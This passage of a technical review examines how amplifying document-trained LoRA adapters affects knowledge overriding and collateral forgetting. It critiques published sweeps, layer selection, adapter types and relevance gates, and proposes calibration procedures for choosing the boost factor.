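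There may also be a threshold in the weights. A weight matrix stretches some directions much more than others, and low-rank training can add a strongly stretched direction, called an intruder dimension, that resembles none of the original ones. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that shrinking these intruder dimensions after training greatly reduced forgetting and barely lowered accuracy on the new task. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts, from the original weights alone, how strong an update must be before an intruder appears in each layer. When updates had equal norms, layers above their threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. If adapters generated by hypernetworks behave the same way, a small increase in β could push a layer over its threshold and do far more harm than the previous increase. This is still a conjecture, because both studies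 concern adapters trained by gradient descent.

### Multiplying one matrix or both

β should multiply an adapter's update only once, because applying it to both A and B gives

(βB)(βA) = β²BA

so a nominal β of 3 becomes 9. Multiplying each matrix by √β avoids the problem.

Cheng and colleagues checked this on 30 deep conflicts and 30 questions about invented entities, boosting the top quarter of the layers with a nominal β of 1.75. Scaling A alone by β, B alone by β, or both by √β gave identical scores, with 43% of the conflicts overridden, up from 23% without a boost, and 90% of the novel facts recalled, down from 97%. Scaling both matrices by the full β overrode 67% of the conflicts and left recall at 87%. This mistake could be taken for a better method, because it overrides seven more conflicts and loses only one more novel fact.

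### The SQuAD curve

Cheng and colleagues also ran the most detailed sweep of a boosted document adapter, on Gemma-2B. The table combines their results for 69 deep conflicts, 120 novel facts and 200 SQuAD questions.

| β | Deep conflicts, selective (%) | Novel facts, selective (%) | SQuAD F1, selective | SQuAD F1, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4 | 99.2 | 69.96 | 69.96 |
| 1.75 | 60.9 | 97.5 | 69.57 | 68.23 |
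| 2.5 | 69.6 | 96.7 | 63.85 | 59.26 |
| 3 | 76.8 | 96.7 | 64.15 | 47.5 |

Since these SQuAD scores almost certainly measure recall of a passage stored in the adapter, the curve is only indirect evidence about unrelated questions.

With uniform boosting, the loss clearly accelerates. It was 1.7 points at β = 1.75 and 22.5 points at β = 3, whereas linear growth from β = 1 to β = 3 would have given a loss of 8.4 points at β = 1.75. With selective boosting, the score drops by about 6 points between β = 1.75 and 2.5 and then levels off. The last two scores differ by far too little to suggest a recovery.

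At β = 1.75, the setting Cheng and colleagues recommend for selective boosting, the two methods differ by only 1.3 points, which could easily be noise on 200 questions. The advantage of selective boosting is convincing only at higher strengths. At β = 3, it is 16.7 points. Cheng and colleagues report about 22 points, but that figure is how far uniform boosting fell below its own starting score.

Comparing the methods at equal β also favours selective boosting, because it amplifies only a quarter of the layers. A fairer comparison would measure the damage when both methods give the same benefit. Cheng and colleagues come closest to this in a 32-question test, where both methods overrode 9 of 12 conflicts at β = 2. On the eight questions that combine an old fact with a new one, selective boosting got six right, uniform boosting four and the plain adapter five, but eight questions are too few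 to show which method does less harm.

Elsewhere in the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that uniform boosting at β = 2 cut the SQuAD score from 73.0 to 21.7. That result and the 200-question curve cannot both describe the same procedure, because on the curve uniform boosting stays within about 4 points of the starting score up to β = 2 and still scores 47.5 at β = 3.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the 21.7 to the "full SQuAD scale", but the same passage gives selective boosting a gain of 3 points, from 73.0 to 76.0. That matches the gain they later traced to a subset of 50 questions, so the 21.7 may come from the same early run. Sampling noise can't explain the conflict, since the standard error of an average F1 over 50 questions is at most about 7 points. The early code may have multiplied both A and B by 2, for a true boost of 4. Extending the last stretch of the 200-question curve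 to β = 4 gives a score of about 24. This is a guess that only the original code or a rerun could confirm. Until then, the 200-question curve is the better evidence, because it compares both methods on the same questions and Cheng and colleagues present it as a correction of the smaller run.

They also tried stronger conflict-aware boosting. Raising β from 2.0 to 2.5 increased success on deep conflicts from 71.0% to 78.3%, while recall of novel facts fell by one question out of 60. They therefore recommend 2.5 as a conservative default for users who want to protect recall of novel facts, and expect unrelated questions to be largely unaffected. But novel facts come from the injected documents, so recalling them is part of the adapter's benefit and doesn't measure collateral damage. Gemma-2B's TruthfulQA score had already fallen sharply at β = 2.0, and the selective SQuAD score had fallen 6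 points by β = 2.5.

### Which layers to amplify

Selective boosting assumes that the layers with the largest updates carry the document's content. The evidence is the 30-question test mentioned earlier. Boosting the top quarter of layers at β = 1.75 overrode 43% of conflicts, compared with 31.3% for a random quarter (with a spread of 3.0 points over five random choices) and 23% for the bottom quarter. Cheng and colleagues say the bottom quarter scored below the plain adapter, but their figures for the two are equal.

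The gap between the top quarter of layers and a random quarter is fewer than four questions out of 30. The spread of 3.0 points covers only the choice of layers, so it understates the uncertainty. The three choices also increase the norm of the update by different amounts. With β = 1.75, an update of norm 4 grows by 3, while an update of norm 1 grows by only 0.75 and would need β = 4 to grow by 3. A control that matches the added norm would show whether the top layers are better places to boost or just receive a larger boost.

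Another of their experiments suggests that norm is an imperfect guide to which layers matter most. When they switched off the adapter in one layer of Gemma-2B at a time, overriding suffered most in the runs for layers 8, 12 and 14. They conclude that the ranking by norm picks exactly these layers, but layer 8 is not among the six they list as regularly in the top quarter. Switching off the adapter in the last third of the layers lowered success from 71.0% to 17.4%, the largest drop for any third, although most of the regularly boosted layers are in the middle.

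All of these tests measure the benefit of boosting. Cheng and colleagues did not ask unrelated questions after boosting random or bottom layers, so there is no direct evidence that choosing the top quarter limits damage. Boosting the layers that best override a fact could also do the most damage to everything else.

*LiNeS* (2024) measured both sides of this trade-off in fine-tuned models. It multiplies the update in layer ℓ of L by

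γ + (1 − γ)(ℓ − 1)/(L − 1)

which rises evenly from γ in the first layer to 1 in the last. Shrinking the early layers' updates in this way changed accuracy on the target task by only 0.2% and improved performance on control tasks by 10%, compared with the ordinary fine-tuned model. In that setting, the early layers did much of the damage and provided little of the benefit. *The Intruder Threshold* reports a similar gain from giving each layer its own limit, which cut forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model at no cost to the new task. The last layers may carry risks of their own. When Zheng and colleagues added a vector to SHINE's hidden states to make the model favour the adapter's answer, they left out the final three layers because changes there severely disrupted the output. An evaluator could therefore test several layer choices on unrelated questions, with β adjusted so that each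 choice overrides the same share of conflicts.

### One boost factor is a different dose in each model

The largest product of the norms of A and B in any layer was 0.27 on Qwen-4B, compared with about 1.0 on Gemma-2B. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that Qwen-4B's smaller adapters needed a proportionally larger boost. When they raised β to 3.0, Qwen-4B's success rate across all 194 conflicts rose from 35.6% to 74.7%.

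This adjustment is in the right direction but isn't proportional. Gemma's largest layer has a size of 1.75 after the standard selective boost, and Qwen would need a β of about 6.5 to match it. At β = 3.0, Qwen's largest layer reaches only 0.81, yet Qwen overrode more conflicts than Gemma did with selective boosting (69.6%). Adapter norm alone is therefore not a common measure of dose across models. The same update has more effect in a model with smaller weights and hidden states, or with weaker priors about the facts in question. The product of the norms can also overstate the size of BA, since B may barely amplify the directions that A outputs.

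A more comparable measure is the size of the shift relative to the layer's normal output, on text that has nothing to do with the document:

relative shift = ‖β(α/r)BAx‖ / ‖Wx‖

Another measure is the average KL divergence between the base and adapted models' next-word probabilities on such text, which reflects the combined effect of all the layers. An evaluator could use either measure to compare two models at the same level of disturbance, though the models may still differ in how much damage they show.

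The scale α also complicates comparisons, because it is fixed before training and affects how the adapter trains. An adapter trained with twice the α ends up with a different A and B, so it isn't equivalent to the original adapter with β = 2, even though doubling α or β has the same effect in the formula for the adapted weights when A and B are held fixed. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) found that raising α led to lower losses than raising the learning rate could reach.

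### What other sweeps found

Amplification has its largest effect on a different kind of adapter. Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, add small corrections to a model's hidden states between layers without changing the weight matrices. They trained two versions on computer code, one with corrections at six layers and one with a correction at a single middle layer, and then multiplied the corrections by up to 3. They measured perplexity, which is 1 for a model that predicts every token with certainty and rises as its predictions get worse. The base model scored 5.34. The last two columns show the extra loss per token, calculated as the natural log of each published perplexity minus the natural log of the perplexity at strength 1.

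| Strength | Perplexity, six layers | Perplexity, one layer | Extra loss, six layers | Extra loss, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.12 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.72 | 1.45 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 219.37 | 5.51 | 4.85 | 1.03 |

Ekin and colleagues can't fully explain the contrast, but suspect that the effect accumulates over the layers. The contrast looks less mysterious when measured in loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. At every strength above 1, the six-layer version has between 4.4 and 4.8 times the extra loss of the single-layer one. That is less than six times, so these results don't require the corrections to compound from layer to layer. In both versions, doubling the overshoot from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the extra loss by about 4, as the β² term predicts, and doubling the overshoot again multiplies the extra loss by a little over 3.

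The six-layer version also has six times as many weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers. Because the text was of the same kind as the training data, the rise to 219 shows that too much amplification can destroy what an adapter has learned, but it doesn't measure harm to unrelated abilities.

Two other studies found that trained adapters often work best below their full strength. Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, trained some adapters on about 17,000 Portuguese reports on oil-well drilling and others on questions and answers about such reports. They tested strengths from 0.1 to 1 with the relevant text in the prompt, and scored the answers with BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of the reference answer. Hu, Cao and Yang (2026),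 in *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering*, similarly varied adapter strength on multiple-choice questions about recordings. Their adapters had a scale of 4 during training, so the table shows their published scale values divided by 4, which makes β = 1 the trained strength. MOSS-Audio appears twice because they tested it with two prompts, one asking for the full answer and the other for just its letter.

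| Study | Model and training | Best β | Score at best β | Score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerra and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, reports | 0.3 | 71.9 | 68.8 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, reports | 0.4 | 68.5 | 63.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, questions | 0.7 | 75.7 | 74.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 0.8 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni, free-form reasoning | 0.5 | 61.1 | 58.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni, structured reasoning | 1 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
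| | MOSS-Audio, full answer | 0.125 | 67.0 | 58.2 |
| | MOSS-Audio, letter only | 0.25 | 67.5 | 60.4 |

Without an adapter, MOSS-Audio scored 66.0% and 67.7%, so the trained adapters lowered its accuracy by more than 7 points even on the task they were trained for. Weakening them removed nearly all of that loss. The adapters trained on raw drilling reports also did best at low strengths. Guerra and colleagues suggest that training on plain text interferes with a chat model's ability to follow instructions, which a weaker adapter would preserve.

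Both studies picked the best strength on the same questions they used to report its score. With ten strengths, one will often come out ahead by luck, so the gains of about 1 point are doubtful, but those of 7 to 9 points are too large to dismiss as luck. Neither study tested unrelated abilities. Still, β = 1 is only the strength used in training, and for some adapters it is already too high.

### Choosing β on one set of questions and measuring damage on another

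Cheng and colleagues chose their boost factors on KID-Bench, then kept them fixed for 30 conflict questions on new subjects. Selective boosting raised success on these questions from 50.0% to 70.0%, so the benefit extended beyond the questions used for tuning. For a new model, they suggest finding β with a probe of 20 to 30 questions. That may be enough to detect a large benefit, but it is far too few to put a useful upper limit on the damage, and choosing β only by success on conflict questions will tend to favour the strongest boost.

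Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, used a better procedure for adapters trained on logic problems. They tried strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a set of calibration questions and measured the share of the base model's right answers that each strength turned wrong. They then calculated an upper confidence limit on each share, adjusted for making four comparisons, and chose the largest strength for which this limit was at most 10% at that strength and every smaller one. If no strength qualified, they switched the adapter off.

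The condition on smaller strengths guards against choosing a high strength because of a lucky result. Of 24 adapters, 17 kept their full strength, six dropped to 0.75 and one dropped to 0.5. On a separate set of final questions, the number of adapters that turned more than 10% of right answers wrong fell from four to one, and the remaining one exceeded the limit only slightly, at 10.11%. Liu and colleagues conclude that their rule reduces the harm but does not guarantee that an adapter will stay within the limit.

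The same procedure would work for a boosted document adapter:

1. Before running anything, list the values of β, the rule for choosing layers and the largest acceptable loss.
2. Divide the documents and the unrelated questions into a calibration set and a final set, and keep all phrasings of a question together.
3. On the calibration set, choose the largest β that passes, along with every smaller value on the list. If the benefit stops growing earlier, choose the lower value.
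4. Measure benefit and damage once on the final set, with both target and null adapters, and report the result even if it exceeds the limit.
5. Publish the whole sweep, the adapter's norm in each layer, the value of α, and whether β multiplied A, B or their product.

In this invented calibration, the base model knows the answers to 400 unrelated questions, and the evaluator sets a limit of 5%. The upper limits are one-sided Wilson bounds adjusted for four comparisons, the same method Liu and colleagues used.

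| β | Conflicts overridden | Right answers lost | Upper limit on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 4 (1.0%) | 2.9% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 8 (2.0%) | 4.3% |
| 2 | 68% | 14 (3.5%) | 6.2% |
| 2.5 | 70% | 36 (9.0%) | 12.7% |

The evaluator would choose β = 1.5. The measured loss at β = 2 is below 5%, but the data don't rule out a loss of 6%. If the loss at β = 1.5 is 5.5% on the final set, the evaluator would publish that figure. Choosing a lower β after seeing that result would make the final set a second calibration set, and the evaluator would need new questions to measure the damage.

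## How adapter type, size and gating change the damage

Lowering the boost factor reduces both an adapter's damage and its benefit. A developer who wants to keep the benefit can instead use a different type of adapter, change the adapter's size, discourage harmful updates during training, or switch the adapter off for questions that look unrelated to the document.

### The same documents in five kinds of storage

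The broadest comparison of adapter types is *Where Should a Document Live*, in which Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues stored the same documents in Qwen3-8B in five ways. The documents were fictional patient records, research papers, stories and articles, earnings reports, and IBM support notes.

Three of the methods use weights: LoRA, full fine-tuning and an MLP adapter. Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's own weights. The MLP adapter is a small extra network at every layer that compresses the layer's output into a narrower vector and expands it again.

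The other two methods leave the weights unchanged and use the key-value cache. When a model reads a prompt, it computes two vectors for each token at each layer, a key and a value, and uses them when it processes later tokens. A Cartridge is a shorter set of keys and values, trained until the model answers as if the document were in its prompt. Compaction also produces a shorter set, but without training, by picking keys and values that approximate the model's attention to the full document.

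All the trained methods used context distillation, as Doc-to-LoRA does, on the same synthetic questions, which a larger model wrote. The teacher was Qwen3-8B. To measure damage, Rakotonirina and colleagues sampled three adapters from each document set and tested them on GSM8K, MMLU, HumanEval (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions such as a word limit).

| Method | Average score on the documents' questions | Effect on the control tests |
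|---|---|---|
| No document | 24.9 | – |
| Document in the prompt | 73.6 | – |
| Compaction | 73.4 | None at any compression |
| Cartridge | 70.6 | 6% loss on average, mostly in coding |
| LoRA | 64.5 | None at any rank |
| MLP adapter | 62.2 | None up to width 384, then growing losses |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.8 | Severe loss |

The Cartridges lost up to 16 points on HumanEval when they compressed the document heavily. Compaction uses the same kind of storage and did no harm, so the damage must come from training the cache. Widening the MLP adapters caused the GSM8K drop mentioned earlier, from about 92% to about 60%.

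None of these documents is about school mathematics or Python, so all of them are in effect null documents. The LoRA result is therefore good evidence that attaching an adapter need not harm general skills. However, it comes from a single model with unboosted adapters, and it doesn't cover questions close to the document's subject. Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated part of the study on Gemma-3-12B but give control scores there only for Cartridges, which did far more harm. The GSM8K score fell from 88.7% to 36.1%, with a spread of ±23.9 points.

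The wide adapters' size could bring little benefit. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on random tokens and found that LoRA can store 2 to 3.4 bits per weight. At 2 bits, a rank-64 LoRA on Qwen3-8B could hold over 200 million bits, about a thousand times the information in a 12,000-token patient record.

### Does low rank protect the model?

Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that LoRA preserves general ability because its update has low rank. They note that LoRA did less harm than MLP adapters with the same number of weights.

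In Qwen3-8B, a rank-64 LoRA on the feed-forward block's three matrices is the same size as an MLP adapter of width 384, and both were harmless. The hidden state has 4,096 entries and the feed-forward block expands it to 12,288, so a LoRA of rank r has 3r(4,096 + 12,288) = 49,152r weights per layer, while an MLP adapter of width d has 2 × 4,096 × d = 8,192d. Only larger MLP adapters did damage. Besides having a higher rank, they differ from LoRA because they act on the whole layer's output and include a non-linear step.

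The learning rate mattered at least as much as width. Rakotonirina and colleagues trained most adapters at a rate of 0.0001 but had to lower it to 0.00002 for the widest MLP adapters. At the original rate, the GSM8K score fell to as low as 24%. The fivefold higher rate lowered the score by about 36 points at the same width, slightly more than the 32 points lost by widening the adapter. Width and learning rate may do harm in the same way. The optimizer, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so an adapter with more weights can shift the model's output further in the same number of steps.

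Varying the rank of LoRA itself is a cleaner test, but the results conflict:

- *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that rank controls forgetting. After training on code, a rank-256 LoRA scored 0.617 on tests of earlier abilities and full fine-tuning 0.545. After training on mathematical text, though, the scores were 0.616 and 0.613, so the limit on rank gave almost no protection.
- *CapTrack* (2026) found that at ranks 8, 16 and 32, a higher learning rate increased forgetting much as a higher rank did.
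- *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found almost the same forgetting at every rank from 1 to 32 when the old and new tasks used sufficiently different directions in the weights. On real benchmarks, forgetting varied by 10% to 19% across ranks.
- Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that most LoRA updates use far fewer directions than their rank allows. Spreading the update over more directions improved the model's predictions of Wikipedia text at every rank from 16 up, which is the opposite of what the low-rank explanation predicts.

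It is fairer to compare adapters that have learned equally much, since one that learns nothing also does no harm. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, provide the data for this. They taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of other factual questions, and measured its loss on GSM8K solutions (lower is better). These are some of their runs with plain gradient descent:

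| Method | Learning rate | F1 on the new facts | F1 on NaturalQuestions | GSM8K loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, at the lowest rates | – | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

After light training, LoRA and full fine-tuning learned about the same amount and did the same harm. After heavier training, LoRA kept more of the other facts but was worse at mathematics. Halving LoRA's rank did not help. These are single runs on one small model, but they suggest that low rank protects a model mainly by limiting how much it learns.

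### Why other studies found LoRA harmful

Lin and colleagues found much more damage when they trained with AdamW, though the model also learned more of the new facts. F1 on NaturalQuestions fell by 71% with LoRA and by 89% with full fine-tuning. *PaLoRA* (Bilgin, Barry and colleagues) also reports losses from ordinary LoRA, and Pletenev and colleagues found losses with rank-1 adapters.

| Study | Training text | Objective | Learning rate | Effect of LoRA |
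|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Should a Document Live* | Questions on one document, answered by the model itself | Match the model's probabilities | 0.0001 | None on four control tests |
| *PaLoRA*, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 to 1,000 trivia facts | Predict the given answer | 0.0002 | GSM8K down 4 to 8 points |
| *PaLoRA*, Mistral-7B | 100 to 1,000 trivia facts | Predict the given answer | 0.00002 | GSM8K down 3 to 5 points |
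| Lin and colleagues | 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time | Predict the text of the fact | Best of several | NaturalQuestions F1 down 71% |

The learning rate can't explain the whole disagreement, because the Mistral adapters used a fifth of Rakotonirina and colleagues' rate and still lost accuracy. The number of facts doesn't explain it well either. Llama's GSM8K score fell by 4.1 points after 100 facts, 8.4 after 250, 5.8 after 500 and 6.2 after 1,000.

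The training text and objective are more promising explanations. Training an adapter on Qwen's own answers reinforces Qwen's way of answering, including its reasoning, whereas training on bare trivia answers risks teaching the model to stop working through problems, as described earlier. This can't fully explain the damage, because the wide MLP adapters were trained on the same answers from Qwen and still lost about 30 points.

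Rakotonirina and colleagues trained a second set of LoRAs to predict the words of Qwen's answers without matching its probabilities. These scored 60.9 on the documents' questions, against 64.6 for the original set. They do not report the control tests for the second set. Running GSM8K on it would show how much the training objective matters when the text stays the same.

The original *Cartridges* paper (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking, with trained caches doing better than LoRA both on questions about the stored text and on tasks outside its domain. Its texts were much longer, at 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, than the documents in the later study, which averaged 1,000 to 12,000. The harm that Cartridges did to Gemma-3-12B also suggests that neither ranking holds for all models and settings.

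*Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita, 2026) shows that LoRA training can be harmless, but not that it typically is. Ashkboos and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-8B to classify 200,000 financial headlines. They ran 432 training runs and kept only settings that did better than the base model on every test. The five best settings scored 62.5% to 62.8% on MMLU-Pro, against the base model's 62.2%, and matched or slightly beat it on IFEval and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Four of the five used a learning rate of 0.00005 and all had a small α, which fits the other evidence that gentle training does less harm.

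### Keeping the update away from a skill

A developer can also train the adapter to avoid the parts of the model that a particular skill depends on. *PaLoRA* does this with a penalty. It starts by splitting each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by σ, and adds the result to the output along a direction u. To find the pieces that matter for mathematics, Bilgin and colleagues trained a separate set of multipliers, one for each σ, to improve the model's GSM8K score. They treated the 64 pieces whose multipliers ended up furthest from 1 as critical.

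They then froze these multipliers and trained a LoRA on the new facts, adding a penalty to its loss:

λ Σ ‖(BA)ᵀuᵢ‖²

The sum runs over the critical pieces. For any input x, the adapter adds BAx to the layer's output, and the part of that addition along the protected direction uᵢ is uᵢᵀBAx. If (BA)ᵀuᵢ is zero, that part is zero for every input. In practice the penalty leaves a small remainder, and boosting the adapter would multiply that too.

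The GSM8K results on Llama-3.1-8B look impressive, but PaLoRA has a head start. The finished model keeps the multipliers trained on GSM8K, which by themselves raise its score from 78.5% to 83.9%. The table therefore compares each method with its own starting point:

| New facts | Plain LoRA | Change from 78.5% | PaLoRA | Change from 83.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.5% | −4.1 | 79.4% | −4.5 |
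| 250 | 70.1% | −8.4 | 78.1% | −5.8 |
| 500 | 72.7% | −5.8 | 82.4% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 72.3% | −6.2 | 81.1% | −2.7 |

PaLoRA lost 3.6 points on average and plain LoRA lost 6.1, so the penalty seems to prevent about 40% of the loss. The two methods learned similar shares of the new facts, mostly 60% to 65%.

Results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, are easier to interpret because the multipliers didn't raise the starting score there. From a base score of 90.3%, plain LoRA fell to 81.1–87.7% and PaLoRA to 88.0–89.1%. OPLoRA, an earlier method that protects the pieces with the largest σ, did about as well as PaLoRA, at 87.5–88.8%. The programming scores are all multiples of 1/99, so that test seems to have only 99 problems, too few to separate the methods.

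Bilgin and colleagues also tested whether it matters which directions are protected. After 1,000 new facts, GSM8K accuracy was 72.6% with 64 random directions protected, 77.6% with the 64 largest, and 80.1% with the 64 critical ones. Changing the number of protected directions moved the score by about 2 points, with no clear pattern. That variation is much smaller than the 7.5-point advantage of critical directions over random ones but close to their 2.5-point advantage over the largest, so only the advantage over random directions is convincing.

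In a separate test, raising the adapter's rank from 8 to 64 increased recall of the new facts from 60.5% to 70.5% but lowered the GSM8K score from 81.0% to 69.4%. The penalty therefore did not prevent the larger adapter from damaging math reasoning.

PaLoRA's main drawback is that it protects a skill named in advance. Each experiment used one skill both to choose the protected directions and to measure the damage. A document adapter in general use would have to protect many skills at once, which Bilgin and colleagues leave for future work. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) uses a related penalty on changes to the weights that matter most for earlier knowledge. The penalty reduced the loss by about 4 points, but stronger versions slowed or reduced learning.

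Sparse memory finetuning, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, avoids interference by updating very few weights. They replaced one of the model's 22 feed-forward blocks with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a handful. For each new fact, they updated the 500 slots with the highest scores on

(share of this batch's lookups that use the slot) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

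where N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison and n is how many of them used the slot. With N = 1,000, a slot that every batch uses gets a score of zero, so training leaves it alone. A slot that only nine batches use has a log term of 4.6.

F1 on NaturalQuestions fell by only 11% with this method. The comparison with LoRA isn't exact, though, because the model had to include the memory table from pretraining onwards and started with a higher score than the ordinary model. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing pretrained models and also reports minimal forgetting.

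### Switching the adapter off

A relevance gate leaves the adapter as it is and decides, question by question, whether to use it. Cheng and colleagues built a simple one that works in three steps:

1. List the words of at least four letters in the question and in the document, leaving out common words.
2. If the two lists have no word in common, switch the adapter off and let the base model answer.
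3. If they share at least one word, continue with conflict-aware boosting as usual.

When the adapter holds the Lyon document, it stays on for "What is the capital of France?" because the question shares "capital" and "France" with the document. "Which is the largest planet?" has no such overlap, so the base model answers without the adapter.

The gate appears to remove all the damage on standard benchmarks. Averaged over three documents, the gated model scored 10.0% on GSM8K with Gemma-2B and 13.0% with Mistral-7B, the same as the base models. On TruthfulQA, where ungated boosting had cut Gemma's score by 11 points, gated Gemma scored 31.2% and the base model 31.5%. Gated and base Mistral both scored 65.5%.

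These scores match because the base model wrote nearly all the answers. They show that the gate correctly classified the questions as unrelated, but they are not evidence that the adapter is harmless. An adapter that produced only gibberish would have scored the same on every question where the gate blocked it. The gate also removed the gain of nearly 4 points that Gemma's adapter had made on GSM8K.

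On the 20 counterintuitive questions, the gated model scored 65% and the base model 60%. Cheng and colleagues credit the gain to the few questions that reached the adapter. On average, only 0.8 of the 20 questions reached it, which could change the score by at most 4 points. Something else must account for part of the 5-point gain.

The gate rarely blocked questions that needed the adapter. It let through 66 of the 69 deep conflicts on both Gemma and Mistral. The success rate stayed at 71.0% on Gemma and fell from 72.5% to 71.0% on Mistral. The gate blocked more of these questions on Qwen-4B, so Cheng and colleagues loosened the matching rule. They link the errors to Qwen's smaller adapters, but adapter size can't be the cause if the gate compares only the words of the question and the document.

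### Testing a gate

A gate can fail by blocking a relevant question or by letting an unrelated one through. With a document that reads "The capital of France has been moved to Lyon", the four-letter rule makes both mistakes:

| Question | Should the adapter be on? | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Yes | On |
| Which city is the seat of the French government? | Yes | Off, no shared word |
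| What is the capital of Germany? | No | On, shares "capital" |
| Has the date of Easter ever moved? | No | On, shares "moved" |
| Which is the largest planet? | No | Off |

The question about Germany is the most worrying because it is close to the document and would still receive the full boost. GSM8K and TruthfulQA contain few questions like this, so they are poor tests of how well the gate protects neighbouring facts.

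Longer documents make accidental matches more common. Suppose each content word in an unrelated question has a 1% chance of appearing in a one-sentence document. A question with five such words then passes the gate about 5% of the time. If a ten-page regulation raises the chance per word to 10%, the question passes about 41% of the time. KID-Bench documents are short, so the gate's near-perfect results on unrelated benchmarks may not hold for the documents people want to store.

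Missed synonyms and acronyms, such as "WHO" in the earlier example, are the opposite problem. On the same 20 reworded questions, accuracy was 80% with the four-letter rule and 95% with the acronym list and three-letter words. A gate that compares the model's internal representations of the two texts also reached 95%, but needed more computation. A list that covers a test's acronyms will naturally pass it, so a fair trial needs acronyms the list's author has not seen. Adding the list and three-letter words could also cause false matches. If the code ignores capitalization, "Who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*?" could match a document about the World Health Organization.

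Cheng and colleagues also compared their gate with an oracle, which always knows whether a question is relevant, and with a random gate that switches the adapter on half the time. They used 20 deep conflicts and 20 unrelated questions:

| Gate | Conflicts answered as in the document | Unrelated questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 70% | 90% |
| Shared words, with or without the acronym list | 70% | 85% |
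| Random | 40% | 90% |

The oracle's scores are the best that any gate could be expected to achieve with this adapter. Its 70% is the success rate with the adapter always on for conflicts, and its 90% is the base model's score. The random gate's 40% is also close to the expected score, since it turned the adapter on for only half of the conflicts.

The last column can't show whether the gate prevents damage, because there was no visible damage to prevent. The random gate left the adapter on for about half of the unrelated questions and still scored as well as the oracle. The word gate scored one question lower than both. Either the adapter does little harm to the model's answers on these questions, or 20 questions are too few to detect it. A run with the adapter always on would show how much damage a gate could prevent, but Cheng and colleagues give no scores for one.

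A better test starts with unrelated questions that the ungated adapter is known to damage, including many that share words or a subject with the document. For these,

loss with the gate = share that get through × loss among those that get through

Suppose the gate sends 100 of 1,000 unrelated questions to the adapter, which causes a net loss of 15 right answers among them. Overall accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points, which would pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin if the confidence interval were narrow enough. But accuracy falls by 15 points on the questions that reach the adapter, and a user who mostly asks about subjects close to the document would see a loss closer to that.

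For a fairer comparison, the random gate should also switch the adapter on as often as the word gate does, so if the word gate does so for 30% of all test questions, the random gate should too. The comparison would then measure how well the word gate chooses questions, not how often it uses the adapter.
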